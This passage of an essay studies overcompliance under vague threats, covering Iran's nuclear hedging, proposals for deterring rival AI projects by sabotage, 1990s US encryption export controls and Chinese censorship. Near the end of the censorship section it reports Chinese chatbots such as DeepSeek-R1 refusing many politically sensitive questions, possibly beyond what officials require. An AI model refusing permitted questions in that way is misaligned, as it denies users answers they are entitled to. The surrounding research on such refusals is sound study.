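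The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That figure dates from the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the amount, form or location of the uranium. The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded in November that Iran restore access.

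The strikes greatly reduced Iran's known ability to enrich uranium, but its enemies now have to guess how far it is from their red lines. Before June 2025 they could measure this. It is unclear whether Iran will follow Iraq's course after 1981. It has more expertise than Iraq had, and its enemies have shown that they will attack again.

### When hedging pays

An enforcer that waits for a clear violation makes hedging attractive, because a state can get most of the benefits of a weapons program without triggering a response. The calculation changes if the enforcer also strikes states that have not clearly violated the rules. Suppose a state can give up its nuclear options, hedge, or dash for a weapon. Hedging is worth 30 to it and a weapon is worth 100, but an attack wipes out either benefit and leaves the state at −100. A dash has a 70 percent chance of provoking an attack, so it is worth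 −40 on average. The average values of hedging and giving up depend on how the enforcer treats states that have not dashed.

| Whom the enforcer attacks | Give up | Hedge | Dash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only states that dash, 70 percent of the time | 0 | 30 | −40 |
| Hedgers as well, 60 percent of the time | 0 | −48 | −40 |
| Also states that gave up, 50 percent of the time | −50 | −48 | −40 |

Under the first policy, the state hedges by stopping just short of a weapon. Under the second, it gives up its nuclear program, including peaceful enrichment that the treaty allows, so strikes below the line produce overcompliance. A government that cannot give up its program, perhaps because its public regards enrichment as a national right, would do better under this policy to race to build a weapon. Under the third, every state should race to build one, preferably in secret, because giving up its program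 no longer makes it safe enough.

Fuhrmann quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the implied promise "And if you stop I won't." Legislative threats rely on a similar promise. That promise became harder to believe after Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler eight years later. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and nobody has invaded it. Attacking Iran between rounds of talks made the promise even less believable, although Iran's enemies could reply that a country with 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent had not stopped.

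Most hedgers probably still believe they face the first policy. Fuhrmann found in an earlier survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, that attacks on nuclear programs were relatively rare.

### A weaker state that gains from doubt

A government that keeps inspectors out may be hiding the fact that it has no weapons, though it usually looks as if it is hiding some. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, give the example of Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. He then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought that would embolden his enemies.

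In one model, a small power decides in secret whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove, a hawk, or an opportunist who would attack an unarmed country but not one he knew to be armed.

Suppose the small power loses 100 if attacked, or 60 if it has weapons. A weapons program costs 8 and succeeds half the time. Half of all possible leaders are opportunists, 10 percent are hawks and the rest are doves. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power faces a 60 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 60. Starting a program cuts the expected loss to 41, because visible weapons keep the opportunists away, so the small power always starts one.

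Without inspections, the big power can't see the weapons, so having them doesn't prevent an attack. Once an attack has begun, they reduce the small power's losses by 40. A program works half the time and takes 8 from the small power's payoff, so it is worth starting only if the chance of attack exceeds 40 percent. The small power arms just often enough to hold the chance at that level. In this example, it starts a program about 80 percent of the time instead of always, because doubt about whether it is armed deters some attacks. This assumes that the opportunists vary evenly in how eager they are and that few regimes are reckless.

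A country whose nuclear program succeeds may have reason to keep that secret. Baliga and Sjöström assume that a few regimes are reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists. A country that revealed its weapons might look like one of them and provoke the attack it wanted to prevent.

Hawks and doves in the big power benefit from the ambiguity because they would act the same way whatever inspectors found, and they prefer an unarmed opponent. Opportunists may want inspections even if these lead to more arming, since they would learn whom they can attack. The advantage of ambiguity also depends on what weapons cost. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from allowing doubt. If they are cheap enough, the small power will probably build them anyway.

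Ambiguity can also hurt the small power, because some opportunists take the risk and attack. It did not protect Saddam in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the problem arises because the big power can't commit to leaving a country alone once inspectors have shown it to be defenseless. They also note that a half-finished program may invite an attack that a finished arsenal would deter, but they leave this case to later work. That case resembles Iran's position in June 2025 more closely than their main model does.

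### Threatening rival AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring some AI projects before they are finished. They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat alone might lead countries to "self-police" and avoid provocative AI development. The effect would resemble the shadow of hierarchy, except that the threats would come from rivals rather than a superior.

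Dan Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he considers the likeliest path to superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, objects that this line is too close to the danger and too hard to see. Companies automate their research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Building a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, and its abilities can grow after training in ways its developers don't foresee. AI research has no scale comparable to uranium enrichment, where inspectors can distinguish 20 percent from 60 percent.

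MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that states might not know who had sabotaged them.

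Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested that limit. Similarly, courts enforce vague words like "reasonable". States could also clarify their limits through talks, and early, minor sabotage would serve as a warning. They argue that, under most forecasts, rivals would have months or years to react once AI research becomes fully automatic.

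The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. A country can tolerate a vague limit on cyberattacks because it gives up little by staying far from an attack on the American power grid. Staying far from automated AI research would mean giving up commercially valuable work that rivals are pursuing. Countries that feared sabotage might abandon much harmless research, while bolder ones would probably creep forward as Iran did.

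Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's "ongoing" preemption of Iran's nuclear program. They wrote in September 2025, soon after the June strikes. A second war and more than a year without inspections have since made Iran a less encouraging precedent, especially for a scheme that depends on rivals monitoring each other's projects.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. MIRI acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

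## Cryptography research under US export controls in the 1990s

Iran's enemies disagreed about where to draw the line, but they announced their lines publicly. In the early 1990s, American cryptographers dealt with an export licensing office that often kept its limits and reasons secret. Cryptography is the science of secret writing, and the US government wanted to keep the strongest kinds away from foreigners whose messages it hoped to read. Inside the United States, anyone could sell or use any encryption.

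### Software on the Munitions List

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department kept a Munitions List of weapons and other military goods that nobody could export without a license. The list included software that could keep information secret. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested, gave two purposes for the controls. They delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and they let the government watch and influence what American companies developed.

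"Export" covered more than shipping a product. It included disclosing technical data to a foreigner, even on American soil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bernstein vs. United States Department of State*. A professor who explained a new cipher to a class with one foreign student might therefore be exporting a munition. The State Department also treated posting a program on the internet as export. In September 1994, James Demberger of Florida posted an encryption program to an online discussion group, and within two weeks the department told him he had violated the rules. It later warned him it would refer further violations for criminal and civil action.

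Officials decided on licenses case by case. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged how each product would affect its work, and the State Department could refuse a license on grounds as general as the national interest. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. Officials kept some of their reasons secret from applicants, and no independent body heard appeals.

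One rule was fairly clear. From 1992, mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's looser rules if it used either of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the figure and suspected a political compromise. Even this rule came with detailed conditions, which the State Department had published in a newsletter and could change without asking for public comment. One condition set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key.

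In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) needed only one $83,000 machine to do it in the same time. The safe harbor therefore kept companies out of trouble with the government but gave their customers little protection from attackers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the student's machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

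### Daniel Bernstein asks for permission

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had heard that the government restricted the export of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly and help computers store passwords safely. He thought the distinction was silly, and to show why, he wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption system. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish the program and a paper about it. The department replied in August that Snuffle belonged on the Munitions List.

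Bernstein spent the next year trying to find out what he was allowed to do. The sworn *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein* describes a phone call in which an official told him that the department had no "thought police". But the official added that someone who put such information in a public library might face sanctions if it reached foreigners. The rules exempted information in the public domain, but Bernstein concluded that the exemption was circular, since nobody could lawfully publish anything that was not already public.

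In July 1993 he divided his work into five items, ranging from a mathematical description to the program itself, to see which of them the department would control. The department said it controlled all five. He appealed the first decision in September 1993, and the appeal was still pending when a court took up his case in 1996.

Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later the government told him that it did not control the paper after all. Judge Marilyn Patel found it "disquieting" that officials had apparently treated an academic paper as a munition for nearly two years and reconsidered only after he sued. In April 1996 she ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. The government argued in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (1996) that its rules did not restrain scientific publication in advance.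 Later that year Patel ruled that they did and were therefore unconstitutional.

An appeals panel agreed with her, two to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). The majority objected that officials had boundless discretion, no firm deadlines and no court to check them, and added that such power leads people to censor themselves even if officials never abuse it. Less than five months later, in September 1999, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of the court's judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before they did.

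### People who published anyway

Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and someone else posted it on the internet in 1991. By 1993 he was under criminal investigation. His lawyer said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that he had given the program to friends as a political statement and never intentionally exported it. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining their decision. In the mailing-list post *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, McCullagh (1996) quoted one of them warning people not to conclude that the internet was now "free for export".

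The National Research Council's committee suggested a reason for the investigation: two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. The regulations did not mention the number of users. If the committee was right, a programmer's legal risk depended partly on how popular the program became, which the programmer could not know before publishing it.

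MIT Press had less trouble when it published PGP's source code as a book. Robert Prior of MIT Press told the court that the publisher had asked the government whether it was reading the rules correctly and received no answer. The publisher went ahead even though it had heard informally that the NSA wanted the book controlled. Nobody tried to stop it, and the book sold out two printings.

The State Department did answer a similar question about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with programs printed in it. It allowed the book to be exported, but not a disk containing the same programs. Cryptographers asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The committee replied that typing in the code adds a step where an adversary can make mistakes.

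Schneier had also asked to print Snuffle in a book, and Bernstein had refused because he feared the regulations. Given how the department treated *Applied Cryptography*, it might well have allowed Snuffle in print too. But the department had told Bernstein that even his written description was a munition, so his caution was reasonable.

### One weak version for every market

Companies had more to lose than a graduate student, and many stayed within the 40-bit safe harbor. Netscape limited the downloadable version of its web browser to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. It sold a stronger boxed version in North America, but most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 around the world with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the committee expected many of them wouldn't.

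These customers had weak encryption at home, although the law there allowed strong encryption. Cost explains much of this overcompliance. A second version was fairly cheap to program, but not to market and support. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a strong version for the home market alone often wasn't worth the expense. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States. As with legislative threats, an authority could influence conduct it had no power to regulate.

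Fear had more effect when the rules were vague. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of computer users, could also encrypt their messages. Programs that only checked identities were exempt, but most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that did the checking. As far as the committee knew, nobody had obtained a formal ruling on a version that checked identities without encrypting messages. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including exempt ones. Another hesitated to build its software in separate modules because officials might think a foreigner could replace the encryption module with a stronger one.

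The committee concluded that the need to stay "far away from the vague boundaries" was holding back technological progress. It thought small firms, which had no lawyers or government contacts, were the most likely to leave out encryption altogether. The railroad model predicts this kind of retreat when sanctions are severe.

The government's own figures did not show this. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, while companies said they did not apply when preliminary talks went badly. Suppose 100 companies each want to export one product, 40 give up after an informal talk, and 57 of the other 60 get a license. The approval rate is 95 percent, but 43 of the 100 products are not exported.

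Companies were also careful about what they said. Several would speak to the committee only in confidence because they worried that public criticism would hurt their next application. Some that did business with the Defense Department feared losing contracts if they criticized its encryption policies. This is a bad sign by the test of spread, because companies were holding back criticism that the export law didn't restrict.

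Some work moved abroad. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which would add encryption and resell the program, or cooperate with independent developers overseas. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, agreed to fund the development of new encryption software by Chinese government scientists. By March 1996, an ongoing survey had found 1,181 cryptography products worldwide, many of them foreign. But several foreign products that the committee examined had serious flaws, and very few foreign firms built encryption into popular software, so the controls probably slowed the spread of encryption.

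### How much research did people avoid?

One of the best-documented cases of overcompliance is a student project. In the fall of 1995, Lawrence Miller took a computer security course at George Washington University, and he says about 70 percent of his classmates were foreign. His project helped people manage their PGP keys but did not encrypt anything itself. The course required him to put it on the web and have classmates review it. Miller writes in *Declaration of Lawrence Miller* that he and his professor feared this would count as export, so they asked the State Department.

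The department answered a month later that Miller and his professor needed no license as long as no cryptographic software left the country. They could not tell whether the project counted as cryptographic software, or whether putting it on the web counted as sending it abroad, and the department was not bound by its own advice. Although the answer was mostly favorable, the two men did not use the freedom it offered. Miller took an incomplete grade, and the next spring two American citizens from another course reviewed his work. He thought his own classmates would have given him better technical comments.

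Bernstein's lawyers collected other examples. *Bernstein v. US Dept. of State*, an index to the case by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, summarizes a statement by Michael Paul Johnson that dealings with the NSA chilled his work on encryption software and damaged his business. Another statement described how the developers of the Apache web server had to modify it after the NSA classified it as encryption software, although it could not encrypt. The lawyers were looking for harm, so these cases are not a fair sample. In some of them, officials had already stepped in, so those cases are evidence of enforcement rather than of people anticipating it.

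Claims about the whole field have less support. Bernstein said that many colleagues shared his apprehension, and Fletcher and colleagues concluded that he and other scientists had been "effectively chilled". As evidence of self-censorship, the judges cited the National Research Council's passage about companies that kept quiet about the licensing process. That passage concerns complaints about officials, so it is weak evidence on whether scientists abandoned research.

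Other evidence suggests that the controls did not deter much research. The same judges observed that cryptography had "blossomed in the civilian sphere" over the previous 20 years, and the National Research Council reported that the government generally did not enforce the rules on technical data. Most academics could probably teach and publish without trouble. But some researchers may have held back. The internet was creating enormous demand for encryption, so research could have grown quickly and still fallen short of what it would have been without the controls.

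Nobody can directly measure the shortfall in research. In *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein re Cryptography* (Bernstein, 2002), Bernstein said that he had "severely limited" his time on cryptography before 1999. He could show the court papers he had written and held back, but he noted that he could not "file documents that have not yet been written."

The National Research Council's committee could not count the sales lost to export controls, which should be easier to count than lost ideas. A foreign customer might avoid American suppliers because of the export rules or because they charged too much, and the suppliers might never hear of that customer. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Comparing research before and after the rules changed would not isolate the effect of the rules, because online commerce was growing at the same time.

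### From licenses to notification

The committee recommended changing policy to encourage the wide use of cryptography, and the government moved slowly in that direction. In February 1996 it let Americans carry encryption abroad for personal use without a license. In December President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

The government kept much of its old discretion after the move. The Commerce Department still decided case by case whether an export suited national security and foreign policy. It had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Under its rules, putting encryption software on the internet could count as export. The rules exempted source code printed on paper, but the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a computer could easily scan.

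The larger change came in January 2000, when the government let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review and let programmers post publicly available source code if they notified the government. That April, the appeals court sent Bernstein's case back to Patel's court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but his challenge failed in 2003.

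Notification leaves officials much less discretion than licensing does, because a programmer can comply without waiting for them to decide. But enforcement continued. According to *Bernstein Declaration in Opposition* (Bernstein, 2002), the Commerce Department announced a $95,000 fine in February 2002 for encryption exports made without a license in 1998 and 1999. Bernstein said later that year that he was still limiting his research because he feared the regulations.

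The old rules also continued to affect software. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers agree on which cipher to use. In 2015 many programs still included the "export-grade" options from the 1990s, with their 512-bit public keys. In March of that year security researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone who controlled part of the network could make a browser and a website use such a key. By then an attacker could break one in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys. Browser makers then began to reject the short keys, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them.

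## Censorship without clear lines in China

The Chinese Communist Party punishes some speech but leaves many of its prohibitions vague, so people censor themselves and one another by guesswork. Chinese writers, editors and companies often have nobody to ask for a ruling, whereas American cryptographers could at least ask the State Department, even if the answer came late and explained little.

### The snake overhead

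In *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay republished by ChinaFile, the American China scholar Perry Link compares the Party's censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake rarely moves and never makes clear what it forbids, but everyone underneath adjusts their behavior. According to Taipei Times (2024), the image came from Link's unease when he talked to Party officials. Link notes that China, unlike the Soviet Union, never published handbooks of forbidden phrases.

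Link's main example is the arrest of two sociologists, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, during research trips to China in 2001. The police accused them of spying and of collecting "internal" documents, which many other scholars also collected and some bookstores sold. Afterwards a young professor at another university canceled a research trip, although she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She did not think her topic was dangerous, but she did not know which topics were. If the police had said exactly what Gao had done wrong, most scholars could have seen that their own work was safe.

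Link thinks vagueness helps the authorities in other ways. It makes each person careful about more things. It also helps interrogators. Li's interrogators told him that he already knew why they had arrested him, which invited him to confess to things they might not have known about. Vagueness also lets a leader punish an enemy for private reasons while citing a law that hundreds of people have broken.

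But a vague threat also lowers the risk each person sees. Suppose 1,000 scholars work in ten fields of equal size, and the police punish 10 percent of the people in one field. If everyone knows which field it is, 100 people see a 10 percent risk. If nobody knows, all 1,000 see a 1 percent risk. Suppose also that each scholar has a project worth 40. If the harm from punishment is 5,000, the clear threat stops 100 projects and the vague one stops 1,000. If the harm is only 1,000, the clear threat still stops 100 projects, but the vague one stops none. Vagueness therefore deters more people only when the punishment is severe, much as in the railroad model.

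Link has experienced this himself. Chinese officials turned him back in Beijing and have barred him from the country without saying why. He wrote in MCLC's *long shadows of Chinese blacklists* (2013) that clear punishment for unclear reasons makes even observers cautious. In China Books Review (2025), he recalls going through his "errors" to work out which had caused the ban. Liu Binyan, a Chinese journalist living in exile, had congratulated him on finding out what it felt like to be Chinese.

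### Stories about where the line is

Imprisonment, violence and administrative punishment affect far fewer than 1 percent of Chinese journalists and lawyers. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) asked what keeps the rest in line. Part of their answer is "control parables", stories journalists and lawyers tell about colleagues who went too far, to explain why some things are too dangerous to try.

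If an editor loses her job a month after running an article about a chemical spill, her colleagues might conclude that spills are off limits, that the article embarrassed a particular official, or that she had quarreled with her boss. Each explanation implies a different limit, and nobody in authority will say which is right. Stern and Hassid found that such stories usually start among ordinary professionals, although ambiguous new regulations also prompt them. People seldom tell them online, where the government is watching. Some of the stories encourage risk-taking, but journalists often censor themselves more than they need to. One likely reason is that an article that caused no trouble makes a poor story, so people mostly hear about punishments.

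The lack of clear rules has also helped some writers. Critical journalists have used it to expose corruption and policy failures by local officials, which they could not have done under a plain ban on criticizing officials. China Heritage describes how writers in the 1990s and 2000s became skilled at "line ball", or writing at the edge of what was allowed. The term comes from a table tennis shot that just catches the edge of the table. Writers have had much less room to do this under Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012.

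### Companies that answer for their users

Under intermediary liability, a company is held responsible for what its users post. Chinese authorities can fine or close a website that fails to remove content they want removed, according to *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). Individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors.

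A website has less reason than a writer to risk keeping up a post that might be forbidden, because the writer may care about the post a great deal while the site earns almost nothing from it. If a post is worth 0.01 yuan to the site and the fine is 1 million yuan, the site should delete it whenever the chance of a fine exceeds one in 100 million. In practice sites are less strict, because users would leave a forum that deleted everything remotely risky. But a site loses little by deleting any one harmless post, so it has little reason to check whether the post was forbidden.

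In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) set up their own social media site inside China, closed to everyone else, to learn how companies work out what to delete. The forum software came with automatic censorship switched off, but it could hold back posts by keyword, user or time of day, among many other options. The software company's support staff happily explained how to meet the government's requirements, as they understood them, and suggested hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. A new website could therefore learn the rules from its software supplier, which had picked them up from other customers.

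About two-thirds of the sites that King and colleagues tested held some posts for review before publishing them, mostly choosing which ones by matching keywords. The keyword matching worked badly, and human censors had to correct the results.

The keyword lists show how much each company decides alone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has extracted these lists from Chinese chat programs, live-streaming apps and games. In *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (2017), Jeffrey Knockel and colleagues collected more than 180,000 blocked keywords from over 200 games. They found no sign of a central list. Games from the same developer or publisher tended to have similar lists, which suggests that companies wrote their own or reused what they had.

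If the government had supplied one list, the games would have blocked roughly the same words. Some of the variation may exist because companies have different users and add words at different times. But a player could type a name in one game and find it blocked in another, even though both companies were trying to satisfy the same government.

Chinese rules in force since 2023 make chatbot providers responsible for what their models write, which gives companies more to guess about. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models, put 1,360 politically sensitive questions to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which refused about 85 percent of them. Promptfoo had chosen questions likely to cause refusals, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, made a fairer comparison and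 found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign models did. It is hard to tell how much of this is overcompliance. A company may have trained its model to refuse more than officials required, or the model may have learned from Chinese text that was already censored.

### What China scholars fear and what happens to them

Scholars outside mainland China are harder for the Party to punish, but many need visas, archives and interviews. For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, Greitens and Truex (2019) invited 1,967 social scientists in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong to take a survey in 2018, and 562 completed it. Nine percent said the authorities had interviewed them in the past ten years, and 2 percent believed that China had banned them. But 49 percent had at some point changed how they described a project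 in China, and 16 percent had abandoned one because it was too sensitive.

For *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026), Ito, Lim and colleagues asked China scholars in Japan many of the same questions in March 2025. They reached 574 scholars and received 362 valid responses.

| Share of respondents (percent) | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly detained or physically threatened | 2.5 | 3 |
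| Authorities approached their Chinese contacts | 12 | 7.7 |
| Refused access to archives or archival material | 21 | 7.5 |
| Described their research in different words | 48.9 | 16.6 |
| Changed its focus to something less sensitive | 23.7 | 13.8 |
| Dropped a project | 15.5 | 10.5 |

The 2018 survey found a real gap between punishment and caution, but its questions make the gap look larger than it is. Greitens and Truex asked about repression over ten years and about precautions over a whole career. If milder incidents count, such as a closed archive or a canceled interview, about 43 percent of scholars had experienced repression, close to the 49 percent who changed their wording. Describing a project tactfully is also a much smaller concession than giving it up. Roughly 70 percent, the survey's highest figure, agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field, but that measures their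 opinion of the field rather than how many of them censored themselves.

The answers about sensitivity are a better sign that scholars were guessing. Although 67 percent considered their research sensitive, 68 percent had never received any direct indication of this from the Chinese government, so at least 35 percent of the sample must have judged their work sensitive without being told. They may have been right, since officials were more likely to warn a scholar's Chinese colleague than the scholar. Many respondents also said they held back to protect people in China who could not leave. A scholar who drops an interview to keep a source out of prison is giving something up because of the authorities, but it is hard to call that overcaution.

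Scholars with more to lose were more careful. Thirty-eight percent of graduate students had changed a project's focus, compared with 20 percent of full professors. Greitens and Truex suggest that a temporary visa problem may restrain a scholar more than a permanent ban, because a banned scholar has no access left to protect. Pressure from China was also weaker than pressure from universities. Twenty percent of respondents called pressure from China very important to their research and publications, while 41 percent said this of tenure and promotion.

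The Japanese figures are mostly lower, but they do not show that conditions improved. About half of Ito and colleagues' respondents worked in the humanities, where scholars of literature and philosophy had relatively little trouble, and the 2018 sample included many more Chinese citizens. Only 3 percent of Ito and colleagues' respondents had faced detention or physical threats themselves, but 32 percent said that cases of scholars being detained by China or going missing there had affected their choice of topic at least somewhat.

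The effect extended to people who had not yet begun their research. Among respondents who supervised graduate students, 43 percent had encouraged students to consider political sensitivity when choosing a topic or to reconsider a topic they had proposed. Even in literature, the figure was 24 percent. A student who takes this advice has no abandoned project to count, so a survey of established scholars would not capture the lost research.

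### What the censors removed

Comparing people's fears with the real line requires knowing what the censors delete. King and colleagues built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could delete them, and then checked repeatedly whether the posts were still online. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analyzed a random sample of 127,283.

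Before starting, the researchers sorted the topics by expected political sensitivity, with help from China specialists. The censors removed 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics, but also 16 or 17 percent of posts on the others, including a popular online game. Expert opinion was therefore a poor guide to what the censors would remove.

The censors mainly targeted posts about events linked to protest. King and colleagues identified 87 surges in discussion of a topic, which often followed some event. When the event involved a protest, or people who had organized one before, censors removed a larger share of posts than at quieter times, by 27 percentage points on average. When the event was a government policy or other news, the share hardly changed. In the protest cases the researchers examined closely, censors deleted about 80 percent of posts, whether these supported the government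 or attacked it. They left up a post accusing a city government of greed and contempt for life, but deleted one that praised official policy on housing demolition, because it discussed a bombing by a man who had lost his home. They also consistently removed pornography and criticism of the censors.

This study could have missed posts that websites held back before anyone could see them. King and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which their assistants opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted posts with randomly assigned content, 1,200 in all, according to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. The results supported the earlier finding. Criticism of top leaders generally survived, as did posts about Tibet and Xinjiang that did not concern protests.

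Other researchers think the rule is less simple. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, points out that censors sometimes remove material that could not lead to collective action and leave up material that clearly could. He argues that they consider whether a criticism could turn into an attack on one-party rule. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argue that some of the criticism in the original data survived because the government had asked the public to comment on those policies. If so, angry posts about other policies would have been less safe than the 2013 study suggests.

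The findings also reveal little about what happens to the writers. Police can question an author even if the post stays online, and King and colleagues could not observe threats, arrests or posts that people decided not to write. Their first study also dates from before Xi took power. It shows that in 2011 people could publish much harsher criticism on blogs than the usual picture of Chinese censorship suggested, but a journalist or scholar who relied on it today would be taking a serious risk. In *Researching China in Hard Times*, Truex (2024) doubts that even his own 2018 survey still holds and writes that scholars "no longer know where the boundaries are".

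### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

Link calls the vagueness "purposeful", and his best evidence is that Chinese officials can be clear when they want something specific. They refused visas to several Americans who had helped publish *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of internal documents about the 1989 massacre. When one of the Americans asked why, an official wrote back that resolving the problem would require certain apologies for the book. Online censorship also suggests that officials often know what they want, since officials and websites usually agreed on what to delete and removed it within a day.

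But officials may keep their instructions secret for the simpler reason that a published list of forbidden protests would advertise the protests. King and colleagues found no evidence on whether someone designed the rule about collective action or it emerged from the decisions of many censors.

Some of the confusion comes from divisions within the state. The central government supported Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner, but on a local website in his region, censors deleted every post backing him. In 2011 a false rumor that salt protected people from radiation led to panic buying, and posts about it were much more likely to disappear from local sites than from national ones. Local officials have their own reason to be strict because their superiors evaluate them partly on how many protests take place in their area.

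Greitens and Truex found a similar pattern among scholars. Visa problems, which involve the national government, were somewhat related to research topics. Police interviews and surveillance inside China seemed to depend more on lower-level officials managing their own risks, except in heavily policed regions such as Xinjiang. One scholar was able to carry out a project that several officials had called sensitive.

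The limits also change. In the 1980s the Party promoted qigong breathing exercises and set up a national association for them. In the 1990s, after some qigong masters formed their own organizations, it suppressed them as an "evil cult". Scholars in Japan told Ito and colleagues that warnings now extended to poverty, the environment and feminism. Someone who had learned the old limits perfectly would still have been surprised by the new ones, even if nobody had meant to confuse them.

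Link's explanation best fits individual cases, especially arrests in which the police refuse to name the offense. For the system as a whole, the evidence points more to officials and companies protecting themselves, although the Party's leaders benefit from the result and have done little to change it. If the leaders wanted people to know the limits, publishing clearer rules might not be enough, because an archivist would still risk trouble for showing a foreigner the wrong file and hardly any for withholding it by saying it was being digitized.

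## Reading and searching under surveillance

To find the few people building something forbidden, a backstop enforcer would have to watch many more who were not. Goertzel's AI Nanny, for example, would have worldwide surveillance. Being watched might change people's lawful conduct even if the enforcer never punished it. The best-known evidence on this comes from what people read and searched for after they learned how closely the US government was monitoring the internet.

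In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault made the classic argument that watching people is enough to control how they behave. His example was the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower. Guards in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see the guards, so they have to behave as if someone is always watching. Foucault thought that prisoners in this position end up supervising themselves, and that schools, factories and hospitals work in a similar way.

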